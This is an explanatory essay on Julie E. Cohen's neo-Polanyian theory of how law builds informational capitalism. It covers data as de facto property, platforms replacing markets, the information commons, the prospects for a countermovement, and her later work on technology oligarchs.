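# Julie E. Cohen's neo-Polanyian account of property and the information economy

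## What did Cohen take from Karl Polanyi, and what did she change?

Julie E. Cohen, a professor of law and technology at Georgetown University, writes about how law shapes the information economy. She takes her framework from Karl Polanyi (1886–1964), a Hungarian economic historian who explained how nineteenth-century England came to put almost everything its industry needed up for sale, and why people then fought to limit the results. Cohen argues that a comparable change is now under way, from industrial capitalism to informational capitalism, in which profit depends mainly on controlling and processing information. Her approach, which she calls neo-Polanyian, keeps the outline of Polanyi's history but changes several of its parts.

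Cohen developed the account over several years, and the text published last originated first. That text is a handbook chapter, Cohen's *Property and the Construction of the Information Economy* (2018), which she had drafted by June 2017. Georgetown's repository lists it under 2018, but it was not printed until 2021, in the *Routledge Handbook of Digital Media and Communication*, edited by Leah Lievrouw and Brian Loader. A more compact version of the account, Cohen's *Law for the Platform Economy* (2017), appeared in the *UC Davis Law Review* in November 2017, adapted from a book she was still writing. In 2018 she also published an essay on the legal idea that personal data are raw material free for firms to take. Her book, *Between Truth and Power* (2019), followed a year later.

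### Polanyi's argument

In *The Great Transformation*, Polanyi (1944) started from the claim that market economies are unusual. He defined a market economy as a system in which prices alone direct production and distribution, so that everyone's income has to come from selling something. Markets themselves are old, but on his account they were only accessories of economic life until the end of the eighteenth century. Guilds and towns fixed wages and the terms of apprenticeship. Law and custom determined who could hold land and whether they could transfer it. Even governments that promoted trade regulated it closely and left labor and land largely outside the market.

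Polanyi thought expensive machinery explained why labor, raw materials and finance came to be treated as goods for sale. A merchant who sent wool out to cottagers for weaving risked little if the supply failed, because the cottagers lost the work, but a merchant who had invested in expensive machines lost money whenever production was interrupted. His investment made sense only if he could count on getting labor, raw materials and finance in whatever quantities the machines required, and in a society of buyers and sellers, that meant all of them had to be for sale.

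Polanyi defined a commodity as an object produced for sale on a market, and labor, land and money do not meet the definition. Labor is human activity, inseparable from the life of the person who does it. Land is another name for nature. Money is a token of purchasing power that comes out of banking and state finance. Polanyi called them fictitious commodities because people buy and sell them although no one produced them for sale. He insisted that the supply and the demand are real. The fiction is the pretense that these things exist for the market, and it has practical force because it comes with the rule that society must permit nothing that would stop the markets in labor, land and money from working.

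Much of the harm follows from the definition. An employer who has no use for someone's labor power also disposes of the person attached to it. A landowner who puts land to its most profitable use may foul the rivers or leave the area unable to grow food. The harm from treating money this way is less obvious. Polanyi argued that if the market alone governed the amount of purchasing power, shortages and gluts would periodically wipe out businesses, much as droughts and floods once struck farming peoples. Capitalists therefore needed protection from the market too, so his argument is broader than a defense of workers against owners.

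Polanyi's model for this kind of damage was enclosure, in which English lords hedged off open fields and commons, often to turn cropland into sheep pasture. He granted that the country gained in the end, and that enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land. But he agreed with the description of enclosure as "a revolution of the rich against the poor", because the lords took the villagers' share in the commons and pulled down houses that were theirs by custom. The Crown resisted enclosure from the 1490s to the 1640s. Later historians judged its laws futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replied that the laws had slowed enclosure, and that the pace of change determined whether displaced people could find another living before losing the old one.

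Industrial England had no such brake at first, and government action created its market economy. In 1813–14 Parliament repealed the Statute of Artificers, which had regulated labor since 1563. In 1834 it ended the Speenhamland system, under which parishes topped up wages according to the price of bread. Polanyi thought this system had kept a national labor market from forming. Acts on banking and grain imports followed in the 1840s. Administering and policing all this took a growing central bureaucracy. As Polanyi put it, "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not." Daniel Luban noted in a 2017 essay on Polanyi's life and thought that historians have rarely accepted the weight he placed on Speenhamland. But his larger claim, that states make markets, does not depend on that episode, and it is the claim most useful to a legal scholar.

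Polanyi used "planning" to mean society's unplanned protective reaction to the market. Factory laws and trade unions restricted the market in labor, agrarian tariffs and land laws restricted the market in land, and central banks managed money. He called the overall pattern the double movement, in which markets for genuine commodities kept spreading while society limited markets for the fictitious ones. The working and landed classes were the main supporters of the protective half, called the countermovement, and the trading classes were the main supporters of market expansion, though Polanyi thought each class at times stood for interests wider than its own. The double movement did not guarantee a good outcome, and Polanyi traced fascism to the deadlock that set in when one side controlled government and the other controlled industry.

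### Cohen's three shifts

Cohen identifies three changes in this history that together created industrial capitalism. People appropriated newly important resources; they came to think of labor, land and money as commodities; and exchange moved out of local communities into the market. She pairs each change with a present-day counterpart.

| | Industrial capitalism | Informational capitalism |
|---|---|---|
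| Resources | Appropriation of newly important resources | Propertization of intangible resources |
| Factors of production | Recasting of labor, land and money as commodities | Dematerialization of labor, land and money into data |
| Setting for exchange | The market | The platform |

Propertization is the process by which people come to treat an intangible resource as something owned. The abstract of *Everything Old Is New Again*, the first chapter of *Between Truth and Power*, uses "enclosure" as an alternative term and gives data and algorithms as the chief examples of what firms now try to appropriate. Aufderheide (2019), in a review of the book, describes companies that find an ungoverned public resource, people's personal data, gather it up and declare the result their own. This parallels the way lords hedged off common land. How companies can do this without formal title to the data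 depends on legal mechanisms.

Dematerialization is Cohen's term for turning labor, land and money into data that firms can profit from. She pairs it with "datafication", the conversion of daily life into structured flows of data that a company can collect and analyze continuously. For labor and money, Aufderheide points to gig work and to a financial sector that turned itself into an information business while regulators relaxed their oversight. On this view, the older factors still matter. Gig work still needs someone to drive the car, for example, but much of the profit now depends on data about the driving. The 2018 abstract of the chapter is slightly broader than the article and includes new inputs to production alongside the traditional ones.

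Cohen puts most emphasis on the third shift, from markets to platforms. A platform is a digital intermediary that sets the terms on which others meet and trade, and collects data on them. Her examples include online marketplaces, payment systems and virtual labor exchanges. Platforms, she writes, "do not enter or expand markets; they replace (and rematerialize) them." The market of economic theory is an idealized meeting place where supply and demand set the price and nobody is in charge. A platform, by contrast, has software, terms of access and an owner. It is a legal entity with its own aims, so it has a stake in the trade it hosts.

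Cohen names two precursors of the platform. At the turn of the twentieth century, the Sears, Roebuck mail-order catalog gave manufacturers access to customers across the United States, but the company had to guess what those customers wanted. Some three decades later, Nielsen began measuring radio and then television audiences and selling advertisers information about them. Platforms provide both access to people and information about them. Some manufacturers turned Sears down and lived off local trade, but Cohen argues that a seller today increasingly needs a platform to reach any customers at all.

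Aufderheide's gloss calls data that firms have turned into property "the new land" and datafied production the new labor. This is easy to remember, but it blurs Cohen's categories, because she groups land with labor and money as things that firms turn into data. She also argues that Polanyi's whole list of fictitious commodities has changed form, not just that data should be added as a fourth.

Cohen's wording also departs from Polanyi's here. She refers to the double movement by name in the 2017 draft of the chapter, and according to the abstract of *Everything Old Is New Again* she extends it as a "metaphor", but the phrase "fictitious commodities" appears in neither the draft nor that abstract. In both the draft and the 2017 article, she instead writes that labor, land and money were "reconceptualized as commodities". According to Luban, Polanyi's theory has puzzled most of those who have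 studied it closely, partly because it implies that everything else on sale is a commodity by nature. Because Cohen says only that people began to think of labor, land and money as commodities, she doesn't have to defend a distinction between fictitious and natural ones. But she also can't rely on Polanyi's explanation that markets in labor hurt people because labor was never made for sale, so she needs a separate argument for why turning labor or land into data is harmful.

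Cohen also uses Polanyi's title phrase, "great transformation", for the arrival of industrial capitalism, as many readers do. Luban points out that Polanyi meant socialism, the deliberate subordination of the market to a democratic society, which still lay ahead. Cohen's three shifts likewise describe the arrival and spread of a new system, the first half of the double movement. She leaves the protective half to the book's conclusion, "Countermovements, Now and Then".

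Cohen also takes a position, perhaps unintentionally, in an old dispute about Polanyi. He wrote that economies are usually embedded in social relations, and scholars disagree over whether he believed that modern capitalism had really separated from those relations or that no economy ever could. In Cohen's summary, exchange left local communities and was then "reembedded" in the market, which she calls a constructed mechanism. That puts her closer to the second reading. If people built the market, it is not strange that they would build another institution to replace it, and it makes sense to ask how law contributed.

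### Why "ontology"?

Cohen rejects the argument, drawn from Polanyi, that because industrial capitalism needed property in land and machines, an economy that runs on information needs property in information. This argument covers only the first row of her table, although in Polanyi's history the seizure of resources went together with changes in how people thought about production and where they traded. It also assumes that the form of property is fixed and only its objects change, whereas Cohen thinks the form is changing too.

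This is why the chapter's subtitle uses the word "ontology", which in philosophy means an account of what exists and what kind of thing it is. Information property includes patents, copyrights, trade secrets and the looser kinds of control that firms exercise over data. Cohen classes it as a set of "emergent institutional formations", meaning bodies of rules and practice that are still taking shape and that help to produce the surrounding economy while also being produced by it.

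Patents show how firms and legal rights shape each other. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Countermovements to Reinstate Countervailing Powers*, a review of the book, reports that Cohen traces the changes in statute and case law that let companies build up large patent portfolios to use in negotiations with rivals. Lawyers usually argue instead about whether a patent rewards the inventor enough or gives the owner too much control. Firms' strategies changed what patents were for, and the changed right then affected which firms could compete.

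Cohen contrasts this conception with two others. The first treats property as a neutral tool for increasing welfare, with lawmakers adjusting the strength of the rights until the incentives come out right. Hildebrandt finds in the book a sustained criticism of this reasoning, which treats people as separate consumers with preferences and ignores the power some of them hold over the rules. The second treats property as an instrument that the strong use to dominate the weak. Cohen accepts that powerful companies use law to their advantage, and much of her book documents it. But calling property an instrument implies that it is already complete when the powerful use it. If the economy is also remaking information property, then that property is unfinished, and the same institutions may serve quite different ends. Cohen tests her framework on platform businesses' control of data flows and on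 the information commons, where people pool material and share it under common rules. She treats both of these very different projects as information property.

Cohen writes that law for the platform economy is already emerging from the "uncoordinated but self-interested efforts" of companies and the lawyers and lobbyists they hire. The 2018 version of her chapter referred simply to patterns of change, while the abstract of the published handbook version calls the patterns "interest-driven." The lack of coordination is a real departure from Polanyi, who thought the market side of the double movement was planned by reformers with a doctrine and a majority in Parliament. Cohen's new order has developed more in the way he thought resistance to the market did, piecemeal, as different interests dealt with their immediate problems. Opponents of the 1834 Poor Law reform could attack a single statute,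 whereas the legal changes Cohen describes are scattered across contracts, court rulings and technical standards, and few of them were ever put to a vote.

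## How does law turn data into capital when no one formally owns it?

Intellectual property law gives no one ownership of most of what a data business depends on. In the United States, copyright does not cover facts. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Feist v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), it has protected a database only if someone selected or arranged the contents in an original way. Patent law excludes algorithms as such and correlations that exist in nature, which may be all that a machine-learning system finds. The European Union has granted a separate right in databases since 1996, but the largest platforms developed in the United States, which has no such right. Google and Facebook still keep competitors, customers and the public away from their data about as well as an owner could.

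Cohen argues that firms turn data into capital mostly by combining ordinary legal tools, especially contracts and trade secrets. But she begins with formal rights because these changed too.

### Intellectual property as a business asset

The corporate patent portfolios that Cohen describes depended on changes in who could hold such rights. The Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski summarizes these changes in *The Law of Informational Capitalism*, her 2020 review of Cohen's book and a rival account by Shoshana Zuboff. US law came to let companies own patents and copyrights, control what their employees create, and claim later versions and improvements as new property. Film studios could likewise accumulate copyrights and manage them like any other investment.

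Trademark law changed in a similar way. Trademarks originally protected buyers from mistaking one seller's goods for another's. A firm could lose its mark through naked licensing, which meant licensing the name without supervising the goods. The law relaxed that restriction, and in the 1990s owners of famous brands gained protection that didn't depend on anyone being confused. A company like McDonald's can now license its name to franchisees, control their work closely and still deny that it employs their workers. The brand has become an asset that lets its owner earn money from those workers' labor without taking on an employer's legal duties.

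Drug companies and Hollywood rely heavily on intellectual property rights, but Kapczynski writes that these rights play only a small part for Google, Uber and Airbnb. Google did hold an exclusive license to Stanford University's patent on Google's original method for ranking web pages, and Amazon patented one-click shopping. Cohen gives copyright a secondary role in the control of data. A platform can use it to block competitors from copying stored information, or to steer people into using the service on the platform's terms.

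### What happened to mortgages

Cohen uses Uber and TaskRabbit as examples of labor turned into data, and the American mortgage as her example for land and money. The law's part is easier to see in the mortgage because a public system already existed. A mortgage loan combines a promise to repay with a claim on the house if the borrower does not. Kapczynski notes that legal changes in the nineteenth century made it possible to own a debt as an asset, so a buyer could collect the payments without regard to the agreement behind them. In the late twentieth century, looser recording requirements allowed mortgages to change hands quickly.

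County governments keep public land records that show who owns a parcel and who has a claim on it. Recording every sale of a loan took time and required a fee, so in the mid-1990s the mortgage industry set up a private registry, Mortgage Electronic Registration Systems, or MERS. The county recorded MERS as the holder of the mortgage, acting as "nominee" for the lender. Lenders could then sell the loan to one another, and to trusts that bundled thousands of loans into securities, while logging the transfers only in the MERS database. A homeowner who checked the county records saw MERS listed, regardless of who was owed the money.

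A chain of title is the sequence of transfers that connects the present holder of a claim to the original holder. In the public records the chain now stopped at MERS, and the private log was only as accurate as the information its members entered. When foreclosures surged after 2007, borrowers demanded that foreclosing parties prove their right to take the house, and some lenders struggled to do so. State courts disagreed about what MERS could do on a lender's behalf, and in 2011 MERS told its members to stop foreclosing in its name. The registry survived, having made trading faster but left the public without a record it could check.

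### Personal data as a fourth factor

Labor, land and money, the commodities on Polanyi's list, were already for sale before firms turned them into data. Personal data are in effect a new, fourth factor of production. Cohen (2018), in *The Biopolitical Public Domain*, warns against simply adding them to the list, because firms also use personal data to manage the people the data describe.

Cohen calls the legal idea that makes the data available the "biopolitical public domain". In intellectual property law, the public domain is material that anyone may use. A novelist can take an old plot from it and own the resulting novel. "Biopolitical" comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who wrote about power exercised by measuring and managing whole populations. The idea is the subject of the second chapter of *Between Truth and Power*, in a part titled "Patterns of Entitlement and Disentitlement".

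A public domain assumes that a resource is plentiful and that nobody has a prior claim to it. Cohen traces both assumptions to the European conquest of America, where colonists did not count the inhabitants' use of land as ownership. She finds the same assumptions in the marketing of data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. One of them, Intelius, boasted of gathering billions of public records a year and assigning them to more than 225 million people. She contrasts a public domain with a commons, whose members may owe one another duties, such as using the resource sustainably. A firm that takes from the public domain has no comparable duty and may keep what it makes.

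The data are also less "raw" than the companies suggest. Someone has to decide what to record and in what units, and users often sort themselves by choosing from categories marketers have drawn up. Cohen compares personal data to varieties of grain bred for industrial harvesting. Kapczynski similarly objects to calling data "the new oil", because data, unlike oil, do not exist until someone records them.

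No statute declares personal data a public domain, and Cohen concedes that the idea is foreign to privacy law, which starts from the individual's right to control information. She offers the idea, which she calls the biopolitical public domain, to explain why that right so often makes little difference in practice. Because no statute states it, it is harder to check than a change in trademark doctrine. The best way to assess it is to see which legal rules give firms the freedom she describes.

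### Following one user's data

Suppose a runner in the United States installs a free fitness app that carries advertising. The app's owner may record her routes and heart rate and let advertising companies place their own trackers in the app. When Cohen wrote, no general federal law prevented this, though California and other states have since given residents some rights to see their data or refuse its sale. Kapczynski adds a court decision, *Nader v. General Motors* (1970), which held that gathering public information about someone does not violate the privacy tort of intrusion upon seclusion.

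Companies had fought to keep their freedom to collect data on users. In 1994 Lou Montulli, a researcher at the browser company Netscape, devised the cookie, a small piece of code that allows a website to recognize a returning visitor. Cohen explains that firms had previously needed an existing relationship with customers to collect new data on them, but cookies let anyone with a server do it. The engineers who set internet standards tried to give users more control over cookies. Technology and advertising companies resisted, and a weaker standard became normal practice during the delay. Bills to restrict tracking software died in committee in three successive sessions of Congress.

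When the runner taps "accept" before her first run, she enters what Cohen calls the access-for-data bargain, a standard-form contract whose terms she cannot change. She gets the service and the platform gets her data. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has mainly asked whether a company gave notice and obtained consent, so a long privacy policy meets most of the law's requirements. Courts first had to accept that a click could bind someone to a contract, a step that Kapczynski says was essential and that Cohen does not discuss. Cohen argues that once phones and watches collect data continuously, people no longer consent to particular uses, and consent becomes a status they acquire simply by entering the market.

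The app's owner can also keep others out. The data sit on its servers, its contracts require business partners to keep them secret, and trade secret law lets it sue a competitor that obtains them improperly. A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so lawyers long regarded contracts as a weak way of controlling information. But almost anyone who wants access to a platform must first accept its terms. Some terms of use even forbid research that might reveal how the platform works. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made certain violations a crime, although the Supreme Court narrowed the act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to access information do not commit the offense merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Together, technical control, contract and secrecy produce what Cohen calls de facto property, meaning exclusive control that works like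 ownership although no law grants a property right.

Next, analysts combine the runner's records with other information to produce a profile, which Cohen calls a data double. The profile may be wrong about her, but the company loses little if its predictions about thousands of similar people still increase sales. Trade secrecy protects the profile and the method that produced it.

Cohen finds the same division between free inputs and owned outputs in *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors had removed John Moore's spleen while treating him for leukemia, and researchers used his cells to develop a valuable cell line, which they patented. The California Supreme Court let Moore sue over the lack of informed consent, but ruled that he had no property claim to the cells. Kapczynski and Cohen both reject the reading, common among law teachers, that the court refused to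 turn the body into a commodity. The court worried that ownership claims by patients would discourage research, and it left the patent in place, so the cells became a commodity from which only Moore was unable to profit.

Finally, an advertiser pays for access to a group of people who are likely to buy running shoes, usually without seeing the underlying data. Facebook, for example, lets advertisers choose their targets precisely without handing over its records. The runner sees an offer, perhaps at a price calculated for people like her. Cohen thinks the main purpose of the whole process is to capture consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. The runner cannot know how the company estimated hers.

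### Does law build this economy or lag behind it?

Some of Cohen's evidence fits a more familiar story, in which engineers invent things and legislators catch up years later. She describes the first spread of online tracking as an unintended consequence of the search for a way to conduct transactions on the web, and the failed bills in Congress look like ordinary delay. Kapczynski answers with a point from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American legal theorist, that a rule letting the first comer take something is as much a legal rule as one that gives it an owner. That is correct, but it proves little alone, because the same reasoning would credit law with creating everything it permits.

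Cases in which a legal change gave firms a new power are better evidence. In 1939 an influential summary of American law described a trade secret as something in continuous use in a business. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act of 1979, a model law for the states, dropped this requirement and covered even information about a single event or a failed experiment, if its secrecy made it valuable. In 2016 Congress enacted a federal trade secrets law. A constantly changing store of user data fits the newer definition much better than the older one. But Kapczynski admits that nobody has written a full history connecting these changes to companies' efforts to protect their data.

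Medical records are another example, even though health privacy is unusually well protected by American standards. Federal health privacy rules don't restrict records once the details that identify the patient are removed, so hospitals and companies can trade them without telling patients or the staff who wrote them. Kapczynski shows what such data can be worth by citing Flatiron Health, which two former Google employees founded in 2012 to pool information from patients' electronic records. The drug company Roche bought it in 2018 for $1.9 billion.

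Law seems to matter most in dealings between companies. A firm is unlikely to pay for data or share it with a partner unless it can enforce the terms. Law matters less in companies' dealings with ordinary users. An Uber driver learns very little about the company's algorithms by driving, and would learn little more if trade secret law disappeared. Cohen's claim therefore explains how data became something to invest in and trade better than it explains why users are kept uninformed.

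### Kapczynski on Zuboff and Cohen

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, gives a different explanation in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). In her account, Google discovered in the early 2000s that it could use data about people's behavior to predict what they would do and sell the predictions to advertisers. Firms then began trying to shape the behavior itself. She describes lawlessness as critical to their success, because they moved into areas the law had not yet reached.

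Kapczynski credits Zuboff with a vivid and accessible account of these business models but prefers Cohen's framework, partly because it is broader. Zuboff concentrates on threats to individual autonomy and says little about monopoly, wages or the unequal effects of surveillance on poor people. Kapczynski also doubts that the manipulation works as well as Zuboff fears. In the most significant study she cites, targeting an advertisement by personality yielded about one extra purchase for every 7,700 people. Cohen, by focusing on platforms, also covers Amazon's power over its sellers and Uber's over its drivers, neither of which depends on controlling what anyone thinks.

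Zuboff and Cohen's disagreement about law is partly verbal. Zuboff's "lawlessness" and Cohen's public domain both describe companies taking data that nobody had clearly forbidden them to take, and Zuboff briefly mentions some legal protections for platforms. But the difference matters for reform. A new privacy statute can fill a gap in the law, but it may achieve little if contracts, trade secrecy and court rulings already support the companies, unless those rules change as well.

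Kapczynski also argues that Cohen's book pays too little attention to "encasement", the historian Quinn Slobodian's word for putting markets beyond the reach of democratic majorities. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses them. A federal appeals court later relied on that decision to strike down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to reveal their ingredients to the state, which could then publish them. Companies could use the same argument against a law that required them to disclose their data or algorithms. At least for this purpose, American courts already treat some secret data as property in the full sense, so the phrase "de facto" understates the companies' position.

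Companies have also relied on the right to free speech. In 2003 a federal court treated Google's search rankings as opinions protected by the First Amendment, and other courts have held that software is speech. Kapczynski includes Cohen and herself in this criticism. In a case decided in 2001, Cohen was the lead professor on a brief arguing that a ban on software for breaking copy protection violated the First Amendment. She and her colleagues were opposing excessive copyright, but similar arguments were later useful to companies that wanted to avoid regulation.

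International trade agreements can be even harder to undo. The agreement that replaced the North American Free Trade Agreement prevents its members from requiring companies to keep data on local servers, which Canada had required for some sensitive information.

### A legal bubble?

Kapczynski fears that the legal supports of the data economy will be too hard to remove. A contrary argument is that they are weak, and that data businesses amount to a "legal bubble" in which investors have paid for rights that courts never confirmed. A company with a new kind of product has to act before anyone knows whether selling it is legal. It writes contracts that treat the product as tradable, and investors may mistake a regulator's patience for approval. A court ruling usually declares what the law has been all along, so a defeat can make the company's past business unlawful as well as its future business.

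Europe provides the best evidence for this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a lawful ground for processing personal data. Meta, which owns Facebook, first argued that it needed to personalize advertising to perform its contract with users, but European regulators rejected that argument. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta's commercial interests could not justify such advertising without users' consent, and that Meta, given its dominance, had to prove that users had consented freely. That November, Meta began asking European users either to accept personalized advertising or to pay for a version without ads. The same court had struck down two successive agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, and the European Commission negotiated a replacement each time.

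If courts went further and refused to uphold the companies' claims altogether, Cohen's central argument would still hold, because a market that collapses without judges' support must have depended on law. Her account of how settled these arrangements have become would look weaker, especially her remark that regulators' efforts "seem always to do too little and come too late." Her argument would suffer most if the companies lost in court and carried on as before, treating the fines as a business expense. Their power would then seem to come from money and technical control, with law adding little. Meta's record in Europe is ambiguous on this point, because the company has had to keep changing its legal justification but has gone on selling personalized ads.

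These European rulings also address only half of what Cohen describes, because they limit a company's freedom to take personal data but not its power to withhold the data from competitors. A better test of de facto property came in September 2025, when a US federal judge who had found Google to be an illegal monopolist ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified rivals.

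## Has a countermovement begun, and does Polanyi's pattern fit?

In 2017 Cohen wrote that it was "yet to be seen" whether a meaningful countermovement, the protective half of Polanyi's double movement, would rise against informational capitalism. One candidate was the information commons, a decades-old body of openly shared work built by programmers and later by writers, musicians and photographers. Many of them saw it as an alternative to owning information, and Cohen used it as a test case.

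### The information commons

This kind of sharing depends on copyright. In 1989 Richard Stallman, a programmer who objected to software whose code users could not see, published the GNU General Public License. A programmer who uses it keeps the copyright but lets anyone run, copy and change the code, provided that anyone who distributes a changed version also publishes its code under the same license. Creative Commons, a nonprofit founded in 2001, wrote similar licenses for text, music and pictures that let authors choose whether to forbid commercial use or changes.

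These licenses work as standard-form contracts, like the access-for-data bargain that platforms offer their users. Someone who copies the code accepts terms that nobody negotiated, but the purpose is to keep works in circulation rather than to keep data within a platform. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a dispute over software for model trains, a US appeals court held that ignoring an open-source license's conditions can infringe copyright, so the programmer can claim more than breach of contract.

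Open-source software spread much further than openly licensed culture, mostly because companies found it useful. Almost every large firm needs operating systems and databases, and even rivals gain from sharing the cost of maintaining them. In 2000, IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on the open-source operating system Linux in 2001. A finished novel or film needs no maintenance, and publishers and studios earn their money from exclusive rights.

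Cohen argues that platforms then enclose what the commons produces. Stallman's condition applies only when someone distributes altered code. A company that runs the code on its own servers distributes nothing, so it can keep its changes secret and sell access to the result. A 2007 variant of the license closes this gap, but Google forbids its engineers to use code published under it. Google's Android system is free to copy, but phone makers also wanted Google's app store. To get it, they had to install Google's search engine and browser and promise not to sell phones running unapproved versions of Android. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these terms in 2018. Google exercised control through the store and the contracts around it, while the code stayed open.

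Supporters of the commons also split with users' rights groups over what they wanted from copyright. An open license works only if the author's copyright is enforceable, and it covers only works whose authors volunteer them, so it doesn't help a teacher who wants to show part of a film when the studio refuses. Users' rights groups wanted courts and legislatures to guarantee such uses even when the owner objected. Creative Commons conceded in 2013 that its licenses were a patch for problems in the copyright system and that the law also needed reform.

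The commons is therefore a weak countermovement by Polanyi's standard. A factory law bound every mill owner, including those who opposed it, whereas an open license binds only people who use the work. The commons does support Cohen's view that the same legal forms can serve very different ends. But a movement that relied on private licenses had few ways to resist companies that were better at writing contracts.

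### What would a countermovement need?

The book's conclusion, "Countermovements, Now and Then", looks to politics instead. According to Aufderheide, Cohen expects change to come through social movements that demand governance respecting collective rights, starting from the human rights the United Nations has already set out. Aufderheide sees a difficulty, since those rights mostly belong to individuals and much of the harm Cohen describes falls on groups. She also finds the proposals vague and prefers Nicolas Suzor's *Lawless* (2019), which offers an agenda for constitutional limits on technology companies.

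Cohen warns that any countermovement will be compromised, though still necessary and important. Aufderheide attributes this warning to an academic fear of looking naive. Polanyi's history also gives reason to expect compromise, because many of the protections he described were partial, and some, such as agrarian tariffs, served landowners. Hildebrandt reads the same pages of Cohen more hopefully, quoting her closing reference to a "new window of opportunity that now stands open". She stresses that Cohen's reforms cannot simply copy earlier ones, and adds that lawyers will have to help redesign the technology too. Her example is the European rule that companies must build data protection into their systems from the start.

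A countermovement cannot count on the courts. Cohen opens the second half of the book with Morton Horwitz, a historian of American law who showed that nineteenth-century judges came to treat the common law as a tool for promoting commerce. Their rulings in private disputes favored industrial companies before the famous constitutional battles began. When the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), it was defending a distribution of power that earlier courts had helped create. Cohen sees a similar sequence today, in which ordinary rules about data and contracts settle much of the outcome before any major case reaches the Supreme Court.

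Many disputes now never produce a public ruling. Aufderheide lists some of the procedures that Cohen blames. Arbitration clauses send customers' complaints to private decision-makers, and consent decrees let a company settle with a regulator without making the facts public. When courts do rule, they often look for an injury that has already happened. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Supreme Court held that 6,332 of them could not sue for damages over this because the bureau had not sent their files to any business during the period in question.

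Regulators have related problems. In *The Regulatory State in the Information Age*, Cohen (2016) names three things that agencies built for an industrial economy handle badly. The first is platform power, the ability to link separate markets or control entry to them through technical rules. The second is "infoglut", so much information that disclosure no longer helps anyone decide. The third is systemic threat, a harm that is only a probability until it happens, as in a financial crisis.

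The first problem is visible in competition law. Agencies usually begin by defining a market and asking whether one firm dominates it. Aufderheide notes that they have no equivalent measure for a platform that operates in several markets at once. In November 2025 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's case that Meta monopolized personal social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users' time. But the old method still worked against Google, which federal judges found to be an illegal monopolist in search in 2024 and in advertising technology in 2025, so Cohen's diagnosis holds better for some platforms than for others.

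Cohen does not think newer methods of regulation have solved the problem. They are informal, rely on networks of professional and technical experts, and tend to be opaque and easy for industry to capture. For example, after a 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside assessor of its privacy program. The accounting firm PwC judged the program effective for a period in which Facebook already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained users' data. Internationally, according to Aufderheide, Cohen thinks the World Trade Organization and the groups that set internet standards have widened participation but left companies in the lead.

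Cohen does not conclude that institutions have to stay this way. Her *Introduction: Information Platforms and the Law* (2018) describes legal institutions as arenas where interested parties fight over what counts as normal business and what counts as harm. On that view, regulators can change, but a countermovement has to win them over before it can rely on them.

### From platforms to oligarchs

In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025), Cohen turns from the companies to the people who control them. The title comes from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 defense of a minimal state. Cohen defines oligarchy as "extreme concentrations of material wealth deployed to obtain and protect durable personal advantage." Her definition builds on the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Winters, who distinguishes capitalists, who use wealth economically,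 with political effects, from oligarchs, who use it politically, with economic effects.

Winters calls oligarchs "civil" when they have given up private force and rely on the state to protect their property. In his account, they put most of their political effort into avoiding tax. Cohen thinks this leaves out "wealth offense", her term for how they multiply their wealth. They invest through hedge funds, startup financing and private equity, which together hold more than $2 trillion by her count and operate around the edges of regulated markets. She compares the investors to poachers who profit from the predictable routes game takes into and out of a preserve. These oligarchs do not want Nozick's minimal state, because their methods depend on a wealthy government and a complicated set of rules for everyone else.

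The men who run the largest technology companies have two further advantages. First, they control their own firms. Many founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, owns roughly 13 percent of Meta but casts about 61 percent of the votes. Others avoid public shareholders by keeping their companies private. Second, governments depend on infrastructure that these companies supply, including cloud computing, communications and satellite links. In 2022 Elon Musk refused, without a shareholder vote or government order, a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Russian-occupied Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet.

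Together these explain why Cohen considers such power "largely impervious" to ordinary economic regulation. Fines are less effective when shareholders can be outvoted, because they rely on shareholders demanding a change when profits fall. A government may also hesitate to punish a company that runs its computer systems. Finally, regulation of a firm's market conduct barely affects its owner's fortune or the political use he makes of it.

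Cohen sets up this argument without Polanyi. He does not appear in the introduction or in the part that defines oligarchy, where she uses Winters's theory. But she keeps the term informational capitalism and cites her 2019 book for the way companies reshape legal institutions, so the article extends her earlier account more than it replaces it. In 2017 she described a legal order emerging from companies' uncoordinated efforts, and she now describes a small group with deliberate plans to rebuild public finance and administration. This substantial change brings her closer to Polanyi, who thought reformers had planned the market economy.

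The new emphasis also makes a countermovement harder to imagine. The protective measures Polanyi described mostly went through the state, which the oligarchs Cohen describes are trying to remake. Her main American example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the project Musk led in 2025 to cut federal agencies and take over their data systems. In a 2025 Jotwell review of the draft article, Jodi Short explains why this puzzled scholars of regulation. Earlier campaigns for deregulation had tended to produce more rules, because businesses want rules that stabilize their markets and limit competition. Cohen answers that the oligarchs wanted agencies they could direct, rather than fewer agencies.

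Short calls the account "cogent, meticulous, and frankly chilling", and asks whether administrative law can survive people who defy so many other laws. Ignacio Cofone, reviewing the published article for Jotwell in January 2026, is just as favorable. He takes from it that privacy law has wrongly focused on giving individuals rights to consent, when the danger lies in concentrated power over information. He adds that the industrialists of the Gilded Age controlled the economy but, unlike today's oligarchs, did not own the means by which everyone else speaks and sometimes governs.

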